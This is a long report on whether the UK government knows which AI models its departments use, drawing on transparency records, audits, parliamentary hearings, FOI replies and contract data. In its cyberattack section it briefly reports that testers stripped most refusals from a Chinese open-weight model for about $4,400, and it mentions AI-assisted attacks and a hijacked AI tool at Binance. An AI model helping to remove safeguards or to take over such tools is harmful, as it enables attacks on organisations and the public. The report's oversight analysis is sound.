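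The total also doesn't show how close departments are to finishing. Each organisation identifies its own tools, usually through one official who acts as the contact for the whole department. If that official never hears about a tool, it isn't counted as either published or missing. In *Working in the open*, the Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. It says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, but by its own account the claim excludes tools identified after March 2025 and arm's-length bodies, which do much of the government's direct work with the public.

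### What the records reveal about models

DWP's record *Urgent Journal Messages*, published on 30 October 2025, describes a tool for the online journal that Universal Credit claimants lost in the November cyberattack. The tool reads about two million journal messages a month and flags those that suggest a risk of harm, so that case managers see them sooner. Staff previously flagged messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

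The tool uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that is much older than today's chatbots. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and uses the weights to estimate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. DWP developed the model with 53,635 urgent messages and about 5.4 million others.

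The record shows that in 2024, about 15% of the messages the tool flagged were urgent, and that it caught about 80% of all urgent messages. DWP points out that false alarms are to be expected when the messages a tool looks for are rare. Staff still read the urgent messages it misses, but later, and a person always decides what to do next.

This record is a good source on the model. It gives the model's name (the same as the tool's), version (1) and type, and shows that no outside supplier was involved. DWP also reports that it had considered large language models for the job but was not using them. Anyone compiling a list of DWP's models could confidently include this one as of October 2025. The page shows no later update, so if DWP has since replaced the model, readers will find out only when somebody revises the record. The website and contact address fields both contain "N/A", so a claimant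 with questions about the tool would have to look elsewhere for an address.

The record was also easy to write, because DWP built the model itself and could look up every answer. Records are harder to write for tools that contain another company's model, and a list of models would be most useful for those tools.

A second DWP record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, describes software that scans about 25,000 documents a day from the department's incoming post. The software converts them to text, redacts personal data and looks for signs that a customer may be vulnerable. The record identifies Amazon Web Services as the host of the platform. Amazon rents out computers on which customers can run models from many companies, so the host of a model is not necessarily its developer. The record therefore gives some idea of what DWP would lose if Amazon's service failed, but the host's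 name is not enough to establish whether a fault in a particular model would affect the software.

DWP has been less open about its more contentious tools. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that, after years of campaigning, the department had released operational details of its anti-fraud system for Universal Credit but heavily redacted how it collects, processes and shares data. DWP also admitted that the tool needed retraining and was flagging too many claims from overseas applicants as high-risk. Some secrecy is reasonable because a fraudster could exploit a full description of the tool, but claimants whom it wrongly flags have more reason to want the details than those whose messages go to the top of a queue.

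The repository includes a Foreign Office tool that suggests guidance to British people abroad, a system that gives energy rebates to eligible households without requiring them to apply, and another that ranks garages for inspection by the risk that they are carrying out vehicle tests badly. The Met Office has a record for the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts. The repository's 157 records are not a count of AI models in the sense of systems like GPT or Claude, because some records describe ordinary statistics and one record can cover several models.

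The ministers' claim that the records capture comprehensive information, including the models, is fair for Urgent Journal Messages but too generous for the system as a whole. The scope policy states that "the primary focus of the ATRS is the use case" and that departments have flexibility over how much technical information they provide. Each record, however complete, covers only one tool, and the rules don't require a record for the most ordinary use of Copilot.

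The government could still make more use of the records. Departments email each completed template to the ATRS team as a spreadsheet, with the model's name and version in the same fields every time. Tesseract's dataset organises the records by public body, tool, description and date, so an outsider looking for the models would have to go back to the individual pages. The ATRS team could copy the names and versions into a single table in a day or two, giving the centre its first list of models in use, although some entries would be out of date and Copilot might be missing.

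## What auditors and parliamentary committees have found

The ATRS relies on each department to find and describe its own tools, but outside auditors can also ask about them. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, surveyed public bodies about their use of AI. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that questions officials about the NAO's findings, followed up with an inquiry in 2025. The government was still working through the committee's recommendations in 2026.

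### The National Audit Office survey

The National Audit Office (NAO) approached 89 bodies, including the main departments and most of the arm's-length bodies that spend more than about £83 million a year on their operations, according to *NAO*, an article on the trade news site Government Transformation. The NAO's 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, gives the results for the 87 that replied.

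Of these, 32 bodies (37 per cent) had deployed AI. Another 37 per cent were piloting or planning it but had not deployed any, and about a quarter had neither deployed AI nor were piloting or planning it. The NAO's figure of 70 per cent for bodies piloting or planning AI includes many that had already deployed some.

The bodies reported 74 uses of AI already in place, typically one or two each, and were exploring a median of four more. Most of the existing uses supported operational decisions or improved internal processes. A "use" here is roughly a deployment, so the total does not show how many different models were involved or which ones.

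The NAO counted machine learning systems, such as those that process language or recognise images. It left out simple automation that follows fixed rules, individuals' occasional use of public chatbots, and AI that came by default with existing software, such as spam filters and suggested email replies.

Of the 32 bodies with deployed AI, only 15 said that they always or usually identified uses of AI at the level of the whole organisation before deployment. But 24 said that each use always or usually had a named person accountable for it. At least nine bodies therefore normally had someone accountable for each use of AI, but did not report that the organisation as a whole normally identified those uses before deployment.

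The centre of government has this same problem with departments. In the survey, bodies could not tell auditors about tools that their own headquarters did not know about, so the true number of uses in autumn 2023 was probably higher than 74.

### Why the figures aged

A survey like this measures how many organisations report using AI at a given time. The percentage is informative while only some of them use it, but once they all do, it stays at 100% however much more AI they adopt.

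*Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*, an article on the technology news site Compare the Cloud, reports a 2026 survey in which all 30 departments surveyed used AI, up from 81 per cent a year earlier. The result is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The article does not identify who ran the survey or explain its method, and the only person it quotes is a partner at a public relations firm. The NAO's figure of 37 per cent does not form a trend with the later 81 and 100 per cent, because the NAO's sample included dozens of arm's-length bodies and its definition of AI may have been stricter.

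The same article reports that 63 per cent of departments had a formal AI strategy, up from 35 per cent in 2025. The NAO's figure for its larger group in 2023 was 21 per cent. None of these figures covers which models departments use.

The NAO's definition is also dated. It left out AI that came with existing software, which made sense when the main examples were spam filters. But in May 2026 a Civil Service World article, *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (Gallagher, 2026), described AI in tailored systems, ready-made tools and "everyday software like Copilot". If the NAO repeated its survey with the old definition, it could miss a summarising feature that a supplier had added to a casework system, but changing the definition would prevent direct comparison with the 2023 results.

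MPs have still had to use the old figures. In its March 2025 report, the Public Accounts Committee said that 37 per cent of bodies had deployed AI, based on information the bodies had supplied almost a year and a half earlier.

### What officials told MPs in January 2025

The committee questioned three senior officials on 30 January 2025. One was Sarah Munby, then the permanent secretary of DSIT.

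According to the transcript of the Public Accounts Committee's hearing, Luke Charters, a Labour MP, asked whether AI tools had access to the health details and other sensitive information in benefit claimants' letters. Munby replied that the permanent secretary of DWP was the right person to ask. She did not think she could "answer for every use of AI right across Government in detail".

Munby mentioned press coverage and said that Charters was probably thinking of DWP's "white mail" scanner, which did not yet have an ATRS record. Charters told her twice that there had not been enough transparency about the system, and both times she said only that a record was coming.

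Munby's main answer fairly described how British government works, since each permanent secretary answers to Parliament for their own department. But she ran the department that set the rules on transparency, and she could not tell MPs what data a well-publicised AI tool used. An official in her position would have known even less about tools that had not been in the news.

Charters also raised A-cubed, a DWP trial meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work. DWP had scrapped the trial after stating in its annual report that it had successfully tested several generative AI ideas. Munby did not know the details, but argued that departments should close pilots that are not delivering value. If departments do so, a central list would need regular updates to remove tools as well as add them.

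David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told the committee that departments used generative AI less in decision-making, largely because it was less suitable for that. He expected most tools in ATRS records to use older kinds of machine learning. If that is still true, the records will contain relatively few models like GPT or Claude even if every department follows the rules.

Munby said that departments answer to different secretaries of state, so coordinating them was always very challenging without clear political backing. She thought that backing existed at the time, as the prime minister was treating digital reform as a priority.

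### What the committee recommended

In *Use of AI in Government*, published on 26 March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It pointed to the small number of ATRS records and was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector.

It asked DSIT to write within six months about how well departments were complying with the ATRS, what DSIT was doing about the gaps, and how its spend controls would make high-risk AI safer. It also wanted a system for collecting and sharing what departments learned from AI pilots. It asked the Cabinet Office to consider having every organisation describe its progress on digital technology and AI in its annual report.

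The committee did not recommend a central list of AI tools or models. It treated the lack of information mainly as a problem of public trust and wasted effort, since two departments might pay for the same experiment. The ATRS and a collection of lessons from pilots are reasonable answers to those problems, but they would be less useful to an official who needed to know by the end of the day which departments depended on a particular model.

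The government formally replied in June 2025 in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), accepting every recommendation. But it promised the update on transparency for January 2026, about four months later than the committee had asked. The reply also set a target for departments to publish ATRS records by the end of 2025 for the tools they had identified by March. The Government Digital Service later said departments had met this target.

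To know that departments had met this target, someone must have had a list of the tools identified by March, or several departmental lists. The government therefore had at least a partial inventory of tools in 2025, though not necessarily of the models in them.

Progress on several other promises has been slower. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reports some of the delays. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary on a website that follows Parliament, gives the revised dates that DSIT sent the committee in May 2026.

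| Commitment | Original date | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Publish ATRS records for departmental tools known in March 2025 | End of 2025 | Met, according to the Government Digital Service |
| Measure the costs of old IT systems | January 2026 | Moved to June 2026, then autumn 2026 |
| Track the money meant for fixing those systems | January 2026 | Moved to May 2026, then autumn 2026 |
| Set out how government will buy AI | January 2026 | Moved to September 2026 |
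| Explain how reforms will close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Completed in May 2026, according to DSIT |
| Produce guidance on reporting digital and AI performance in annual reports | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |

DSIT attributed the delays to staffing, reorganisation and the complexity of the work. It said it still intended to carry out all the recommendations in full.

DSIT marked the skills recommendation as complete, but the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote again on 16 June. Emran Mian, Munby's successor, replied on 14 July. Mian (2026) described twice-yearly "Digital Business Reviews", in which the Government Digital Service examines each department's progress with its permanent secretary. The measures in the letter include the size of the digital workforce, staff retention and reliance on contractors, but not the number of AI tools or the models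 in them. Mian also acknowledged that the government lacked clear forecasts of its demand for AI.

These reviews show that the centre can regularly collect information from every department. As far as Mian's letter shows, it has not used them to ask about AI models. The government disbanded DSIT the same month, so other parts of government presumably had to take on the unfinished commitments.

### The incomplete list of old IT systems

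The government has had similar trouble keeping track of its old, or "legacy", computer systems. DSIT's definition includes products the supplier no longer supports, systems that nobody can update, and any others that carry an unacceptable risk. The Public Accounts Committee noted that DSIT's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, estimated that 28 per cent of central government's systems met this definition in 2024.

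The centre gave departments a common framework for scoring the risk of each system, so that they could list the systems rather than only estimate the proportion. Knott told the committee that departments had identified a few hundred systems and rated about 72 of them "red", meaning that failure was likely and would do serious damage. About 51 of the 72 had plans for repair or replacement, while the other 21 still had no funding.

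The number of red-rated systems rose during this work because other systems aged into that rating. Knott said officials had "helped describe the problem but did not help solve it". The centre also had not monitored closely enough whether departments spent the repair money on repairs.

The list had serious gaps. In February 2026, DSIT sent the committee a dataset of old systems and asked it to keep the contents confidential for security reasons, according to Beyond the Vote. The data covered only systems that scored above a certain level for likelihood of failure. Beyond the Vote also reports that in April, Clifton-Brown questioned why the department had not committed to prioritising its investigations of old systems within six months. DSIT replied in May that it could not use its 2024 data to rank old systems across government. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation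 and Technology* (2026) explains that the data was incomplete, nobody had updated it, and a system's risk score was a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused.

Central government also does not always check whether departments follow its advice. In a separate inquiry, the committee recommended that senior officials' letters of appointment include responsibility for digital services and risky old systems. PublicTechnology reported that Mian considered this recommendation "closed", although he said that departments could decide how to implement it and that the Government Digital Service was not monitoring whether they did.

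These findings make it less likely that the government lacks a record of AI models because it has something to hide. It has struggled to keep a complete list even of the systems it has spent years trying to replace, even though officials have good reason to want that list when they ask the Treasury for money.

The comparison also suggests that departments might fill in a list of models once, leave out whatever they had not found, and never update it. In one way models should be easier to record, because the supplier should know a model's name and version, while scoring the condition of an old system takes judgement. But a list of the language models that departments used in 2024 would be of little use now, whereas a system that was obsolete then is still obsolete unless somebody has replaced it.

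### Audit work in 2026

The National Audit Office's (NAO) recent publications on AI focus more on how public bodies oversee it than on how many use it. In May 2026 the NAO issued its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* for audit and risk assurance committees. Every department has such a committee to advise its leaders on whether they are managing risks properly. The guide covers what these committees should consider as their organisations plan, introduce and expand AI.

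In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (August 2026), the National Audit Office made trust in public sector AI central to its future role and promised to provide independent assurance over how public bodies use AI.

This could improve records inside departments. A committee that asks whether a department is managing its AI risks will probably want a list of its AI tools, and an auditor may want to test whether the list is complete. But it would not produce a central record unless somebody combined the lists, and each department could design its list differently.

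### What auditors can find out

Auditors can obtain more evidence than an MP who asks a written question. Spencer received a two-sentence answer and had no power to see anything else. The head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and does not work for the government. The National Audit Act 1983 gives the Comptroller a right to see documents that an audit reasonably requires. If DWP told an auditor that it used no Chinese open-weight models, the auditor could ask for evidence, including contracts and suppliers' security documents.

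The NAO also chose which bodies to survey, so it knew that only two of the 89 had failed to reply. Nobody outside government knows how many tools are missing from the ATRS. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*, now in its 22nd edition, gives updates on the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations from parliamentary sessions as far back as 2017. There is no comparable routine for following up ministers' written answers.

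In 2023 the NAO asked what organisations used AI for and how they governed it, but its published findings do not identify the model behind each of the 74 uses. That was a sensible choice for a report on whether government was ready to adopt AI. Suppliers have since replaced the leading language models of autumn 2023 several times, so an audit every few years could not keep a record of models up to date, even if it identified every one.

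## What information requests and contract data reveal

On 5 November 2026 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the Cabinet Office's reply to a freedom of information request about the AI it uses. Ten of the eleven tools covered in the reply relied on models from American companies. The Cabinet Office withheld its plans for what to do if it lost access to those models.

Twelve days later, the Cabinet Office told Parliament that it did not hold information centrally on specific models. This doesn't contradict the FOI reply, which concerned only the Cabinet Office's own tools. But the reply suggests that a department can find out whose models it uses without enormous effort. The £600 cost limit on FOI requests to central departments covers 24 hours of work at the standard £25 an hour. If each of the 17 organisations in the first phase of the ATRS needed all 24 hours, the search would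 take 408 hours, or about eleven weeks for one person.

That estimate is probably too low. DWP and HMRC have far more software than the Cabinet Office, and finding embedded models would mean writing to suppliers. The figure of ten out of eleven also gives every tool equal weight, whether it is an assistant that thousands of officials open every day or a tool that a dozen people are testing.

### The models behind Humphrey

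Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the organisation Fairly Trained and campaigns against training AI on copyrighted material, had obtained a similar disclosure in 2025. It concerned Humphrey, the package of AI tools that the government builds for civil servants. According to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025), three of the tools used OpenAI's GPT models: Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations; Lex, which searches legislation; and Parlex, which searches parliamentary proceedings. Redbox, a general assistant for tasks such as preparing briefs, used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

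Newton-Rex argued that the government could not regulate these companies effectively while building their products into its own work. DSIT replied that the NHS both buys medicines and regulates them. The developers' names are enough to support Newton-Rex's argument, but tracing a fault in one version of GPT would also have required the version numbers.

The disclosure went out of date quickly. By July 2026, *Building better government*, an official page about the tools, described Lex as a "data layer" that officials connect to an AI assistant they already have, such as Copilot or Claude Code. The model that answers a legal question depends on which assistant the official uses, so a list of models could not name just one for Lex.

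The team behind Redbox shut it down in 2025, after more than 6,000 people had used it, because departments were adopting Copilot and Gemini. The closure probably left the centre knowing less about which models departments use. DSIT's *Redbox*, the tool's ATRS record, explains that the Incubator for AI held "one large account with the providers" in place of an unknown number of smaller accounts across departments. One team could therefore have seen which models officials in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and Downing Street were using through Redbox. A department that buys Copilot or Gemini for itself has its own account, so the centre has to ask it which models it uses.

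The Public Law Project, a legal charity, has used FOI requests more systematically. Its register, Tracking Automated Government, opened in 2023 with about 40 tools and combines FOI replies with official documents and other published material. It concentrates on tools that help officials make decisions about people, such as which couples to investigate for a sham marriage, so it is more useful for challenging a decision than for finding every use of a particular language model.

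### What the transparency records add

The Cabinet Office has used at least three tools with ATRS records that the government built for its own staff. All three records list American models. A fourth government-built tool, Minute, which DSIT offers to civil servants across government, appears to have no record, though the search may have missed one.

| Tool | Purpose | Models in its ATRS record | Date of latest version |
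|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Drafting and reviewing government communications | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27 October 2025 |
| Parlex | Searching and summarising parliamentary proceedings | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 16 December 2025 |
| Redbox | General assistant, closed in 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2 | 28 April 2025 |
| Minute | Transcribing meetings and writing minutes | No record found | None |

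The rules probably did not require any of these records, because the tools serve officials, do not deal directly with the public and are not meant for making decisions. The teams published three anyway. They had chosen the models themselves, so they could fill in the model details without asking a supplier. Copilot and Gemini, which replaced Redbox, usually need no record for this kind of work, so the public got no replacement for Redbox's record, which had named five models.

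The best kept of the three records is the one for the Cabinet Office's *Assist*. About 6,500 government communicators had access to the tool in October 2025, when the record was updated specifically to change the model's version. The record also lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 as the models the team compared at an early stage. By contrast, the Redbox record still listed that tool as "Beta/Pilot" instead of "Retired" in February 2026, although it had closed the year before.

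DSIT's *Parlex* record gives the model version as "2024-08-06 00:00:00", apparently because a spreadsheet turned a GPT-4o release label into a date and time. The record also lists GPT-4o as the model that converts text into the lists of numbers that the search function compares. OpenAI sells separate models for that job, so Parlex may well use a second model that the record leaves out.

Anyone who searched the records for American suppliers would miss all three tools. The Redbox and Parlex records have "No" in the field for external suppliers, even though the tools depend on companies such as OpenAI. The Assist record has "Yes" and lists four firms that helped write the software, but omits Anthropic, which developed the model, and Amazon, which runs it. This makes the supplier field useless for measuring dependence on American AI, although the answers are defensible if "supplier" means a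 firm the team hired to build the tool. *Algorithmic transparency records*, the search page on GOV.UK, has filters for organisation, phase and region but none for models.

Information about a tool has sometimes appeared first in an ATRS record and sometimes through an FOI request. The Redbox record came out seven weeks before the Guardian's article and gave more detail about the models. The Parlex record came out six months after the article.

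Privacy notices are a third kind of document that can help identify the models behind a tool such as Minute. The project's own description, *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, mentions only "a large language model". But Minute handles recordings of people's voices, so it needs a privacy notice, and the Incubator for AI's *Privacy notice* (2026) lists the companies that process the data. Microsoft and ElevenLabs turn speech into text, and Google's Gemini turns the transcript into minutes. The notice gives no model versions, and it still contains a drafting note to confirm which Google service and region Minute uses.

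Privacy notices name the companies that handle personal data, who are not always the models' developers. Assist runs Claude on Amazon's computers, and according to its ATRS record Anthropic never receives the data. A privacy notice for Assist could properly name Amazon and omit Anthropic.

The rules do not require a record for Minute as long as officials use it only for internal meetings. But its developers are also testing it with 22 local authorities, which the mandate does not cover, and describe it as useful for interviews and appointments. A central department would probably need a record if it used Minute to summarise interviews with benefit claimants and relied on the summaries to decide their claims.

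### Refusals and vague replies

Other public bodies have disclosed much less than the Cabinet Office. The National Archives refused a request to name its AI tools under section 31(1)(a) of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. The National Archives' *Use of GenAI* explains that disclosure would be likely to harm its cyber security.

This argument has some merit, because an attacker who knows that an organisation uses an obscure product can look for flaws in it. The argument is weaker for a product like Copilot, which an attacker would guess anyway. The Cabinet Office has also published the exact version of the model behind Assist, the name of the cloud service that runs it and a link to the tool's source code. Unless the National Archives' tools are unusually sensitive, either it is being too cautious or the Cabinet Office is being careless.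 An organisation that kept a list of every department's models would have to settle this disagreement before publishing the list.

Cost is another obstacle. Somebody asked the Scottish Government, which is subject to Scotland's own FOI law, for a list of the AI systems it was using or testing and the purpose of each. It replied that answering would exceed its £600 cost limit and suggested asking about a single business area. This is consistent with the information being held in many places with no combined list. A narrower request might succeed, but the requester would have to repeat it for every area and combine the answers.

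A department can also answer a question without telling the requester much. The blog post *DWP AI* describes a reply about DWP's whitemail scanner, which looks for signs of vulnerability in incoming letters. DWP told the blogger that the model was "pre-trained", meaning that somebody had trained it on a large body of data before DWP used it. The same is true of GPT, Claude, Gemini and thousands of other models. The blogger wanted to know who had trained this one and on what data.

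Even a full FOI reply is only a snapshot. Nobody has to tell the requester when a department changes its models the following month.

### How analysts count AI contracts

Contract data cover the whole public sector in roughly the same format. Tussell, a company that analyses public procurement, counted 2,129 public sector AI contracts worth £5 billion between 2018 and August 2026. Public bodies awarded 453 of these, worth £1.4 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. That is about 57 a month, compared with an average of 17 or 18 between 2018 and 2025.

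Counts of government AI contracts usually start from the notices that public bodies must publish when they award a contract. Each notice gives the buyer, supplier, value, dates and a short description. Analysts search the notices for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then remove contracts that mention AI only in passing. The standard category codes are little help because they date from 2008 and include none for language models.

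Some of the growth could be a change of vocabulary, since a supplier that sold "document automation" in 2019 may sell much the same software as "AI" today. But a threefold rise in the monthly number of awards is too large to put down to wording alone. The £5 billion figure is a poor measure of spending on AI models. A large IT contract that includes a small AI component may count at its full value, and the value on a notice is usually an estimate or a maximum for the whole life of the contract, not what the buyer has spent. The figure also covers bodies such as councils and hospitals, not just the departments that Spencer asked about.

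Contract notices rarely name a model, partly because buyers often do not want to specify one. A department that needs software to summarise letters can describe the summaries it wants and leave the choice of model to the supplier. If the contract specified a version of GPT, the department and supplier might have to amend it every time OpenAI released a better one. Notices also only summarise the contract. Technical details are more likely to be in the contract's schedules, where officials may redact them as commercially confidential.

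Many AI purchases do not produce a new contract. The Guardian reported that the government had no overarching agreements with the big AI companies and paid for their models as it used them, through its existing cloud contracts. This lets officials switch models as better ones appear. The National Archives said it usually buys AI software as part of a larger contract.

The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), citing a Computer Weekly analysis, reports that 95 per cent of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies' services in 2023/24. The Ministry of Defence spent £1.09 billion and HMRC £1.01 billion. AI models can be a tiny part of a cloud bill. Officials told the Guardian that analysing responses to a Scottish Government consultation had cost less than £50, and that using Minute for a one-hour meeting cost less than 50p. Central departments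 generally have to publish a notice only for contracts worth £12,000 or more, which is enough to minute 24,000 such meetings at 50p each.

Departments' cloud bills could be more informative than their contracts. Cloud companies charge different prices for different models, so an itemised bill should show which models a department used and how much it used each one. A researcher can at least use contract data to find out which department to ask, and about which supplier.

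### Models with no purchase to trace

An itemised cloud bill would still miss embedded models, because the supplier pays for those and charges the department for the finished product. Copilot is an example of AI added to an existing purchase. In Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, a pseudonymous senior official who was sceptical about Copilot's benefits said that Microsoft had bundled it into Office subscriptions, raising the price by roughly 6 per cent for UK government customers. On a notice for a department's Office licences, that increase could look like ordinary inflation.

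Open-weight models are even harder to trace through spending, since a department can download one for free. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, described how the Department for Business and Trade had begun to run such models itself. Staff wanted to use language models on confidential material, for instance to find common themes in the articles of trade agreements or to analyse consultation responses. Sending the text to a public chatbot could have exposed trade negotiations or companies' data.

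The department responded by putting the models on Data Workspace, its internal platform for data analysis. They run on powerful processors the department rents from Amazon, within a private network cut off from the public internet. Staff send work to the models using a small software package the department wrote. The first trial had 15 users. Lambert mentions Llama, from the American company Meta, and Mistral, from the French company of that name, as examples of models that need this kind of hardware, but does not say which models the department chose.

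In this arrangement, Amazon charges for computing time. The bill would look much the same whether the processors were running Llama, Mistral or a Chinese model, so nobody could answer Spencer's question from the contract or the invoice. The department is well placed to answer it because its data team decides which models to install and monitors how people use them. Sharing one platform saves money on processors and makes it easier to keep a list of the models.

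Before the platform existed, some of the department's teams had been using open models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The models were free and ran on ordinary processors, so unless each team told somebody, the department could have learned about them only by searching its own computers.

Free chatbots pose a similar problem. According to the Redbox record, the Cabinet Office had banned access to ChatGPT. A department can enforce such a ban on its own network, but if an official uses a free chatbot on a personal phone, the department has no contract, no bill and no log of which model produced the answer.

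## Whether a record of models would help in a cyberattack or a loss of access

From what ministers have said, the AI used in the November attack on DWP belonged to the attackers, so a central register of the government's own models would not have included it.

### What ministers have disclosed about AI in the attack

Ministers have published their conclusion but almost none of their reasoning. Burnham based the conclusion on the speed and nature of the activity but, as Martin points out, did not say what the attack involved, or whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. A hacker can use AI by asking a chatbot to correct some code or by leaving an agent to work on a network unsupervised.

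Speed alone is weak evidence of either. Hackers had programs that could try thousands of passwords or scan a whole network in minutes long before language models existed. The "nature" of the activity could be better evidence, for example if the attackers' software changed its approach sensibly each time a defence stopped it. But the government has not said what it saw, or which agency judged that AI was involved.

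DWP may never say much more about the attack. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), which draws on The Register's reporting, notes that McFadden declined to commit to fully disclosing the attack's scope, origin and cost, arguing that too much detail could help future attackers. The 29 November version of DWP's public notice about the incident did not mention AI. Neither did the department's 7 December reply to Plaid Cymru MP Ann Davies, which UK Parliament lists as number 48246 and which refers only to "suspicious activity within our systems".

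Canada's government similarly said on 30 November that unauthorised activity in its networks "appears to be the result of" attackers using AI-enabled tools. One target was the online system that exporters use to apply for permits. Neither government has published technical evidence or identified the attackers' tools, according to KBY Technologies.

No minister has suggested that the attackers used, damaged or got in through one of DWP's own models, but the government has not explained how they got in, so nobody has ruled it out. The government's chief information security officer is to examine the attack and the department's handling of it. The findings could settle the question if enough of them become public.

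### A list of models or a list of weaknesses

Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It stressed that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. Canada's statement explains that AI still makes a difference because attackers find and use weaknesses more quickly, which gives defenders less time to respond.

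A department defending against attacks like these needs a list of its computers and software, with the version of each program and the person responsible for updating it. If a flaw in a common remote-login program becomes public on Monday and attackers with AI can exploit it by Tuesday, DWP has Monday night to find every server that runs the program. A record showing that its letter scanner uses Claude would not help it find those servers.

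Martin reports that when the government launched its Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026, it admitted that its approach to its own cyber security had failed. It also said it could not meet its target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030. A department with enough staff to complete only one list this winter should probably list its servers before its AI models.

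An organisation's record of the AI models it uses may have little to do with the model an attacker uses. A report published on 20 November by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank could have been attacked this way even if it used no DeepSeek models and had a complete record of the models it did use.

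Attackers can also easily get capable models. The House report cites an assessment that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack programs on its own. With its original safeguards, the model refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests. Testers cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). Attackers can run such a model on their own computers without an account that a developer could close.

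The published evidence gives no good reason to think a register of models would have prevented the DWP attack or shortened the outage. A register could have helped if the attackers had exploited one of the department's AI tools, but mainly afterwards, when other departments with the same tool would have needed to check theirs.

### When a list of models does matter

A fault in a model is a better reason to keep a list. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A department that learned of such a fault would want to find the teams that had used the model and every program they had written with it. Some of those teams might have switched to another model months earlier, so the list would need to keep old entries as well as current ones.

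The record would also need to show what each model was built from. Anysphere, an American company, sells a popular coding tool called Cursor with its own model, Composer 2. According to the House report, Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. If a department had listed "Composer 2, Anysphere", the entry would have been accurate, but a search for Moonshot's models would have missed it.

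If attackers break into the company that runs a model, officials need to know which departments sent that company personal data, even if the model itself is sound. Searching only for the developer's name could alert the wrong people, because a tool such as Assist runs its model on another company's computers.

Attackers can also take over the victim's own AI tool. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

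The model's name would be of limited use in a case like Binance's, where the tool's permissions matter more. A thief could do much less with an assistant that can only summarise text than with one that can change the bank account into which DWP pays someone's pension. After an attack through one such tool, officials would want to find every other tool with similar permissions, whichever model it used.

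The last case is a sudden loss of access, where the model's name and developer matter most. In June 2026 the United States limited access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's disclosure about its own tools suggests that British departments depend heavily on American models. Because the limits involved both developers at once, a team that planned to switch from Claude to GPT in an emergency could have found both unavailable.

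A developer can stop offering a model over the internet, but it cannot easily take back an open-weight model that a department has downloaded and runs itself. Departments worried about losing access to American models therefore have a reason to use open-weight ones, including the Chinese models that worry Spencer.

### A model withdrawn at noon

Suppose an American company withdraws one version of a model at noon on a Tuesday. Developers usually announce a model's retirement well in advance, so a withdrawal without notice would probably follow a government order, a serious fault or a commercial dispute. Four British government services depend on this version:

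- A chatbot on a department's website starts showing visitors an error message.
- A scanner that flags letters from people at risk of harm keeps running but flags nothing. Staff see an empty queue and assume it is a quiet afternoon.
- A tool that summarises consultation responses switches automatically to another model. It still produces summaries, but nobody has tested the new model on this work.
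- A casework system stops summarising letters. Its British supplier reaches the model through the developer's online service and knows what has happened, but has dozens of customers to contact.

Even without a register, the department would soon hear about problems with the chatbot, because the public would complain. The scanner is more dangerous because it fails silently, and people can't tell that it has missed their letters. The table shows what an official at the centre would have to do.

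| Step | Without a register | With a register | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tools that use the model | Ask every department, which then asks its teams and suppliers | Search the list | Developer, model, version, the model it was built from, and the company that hosts it |
| Check what has happened to each service | Wait for reports of errors, and probably miss the scanner | Ask each listed team to test its tool | The service that uses the tool, and its purpose |
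| Decide what to deal with first | Compare reports as they arrive | Start with the services whose failure would do most harm | Who is affected if the tool stops or gives poor results |
| Reach someone who can act | Search for the right team | Call the person responsible | A named owner and a supplier contact, both reachable out of hours |
| Keep the service going | Leave each team to improvise | Use the backup that the team has already tested | The replacement model or manual procedure, and how long the change takes |
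| Look for tools that the list missed | Keep asking until every department has replied | Ask the departments whose entries are old or incomplete | The date of the last check, and how somebody made it |

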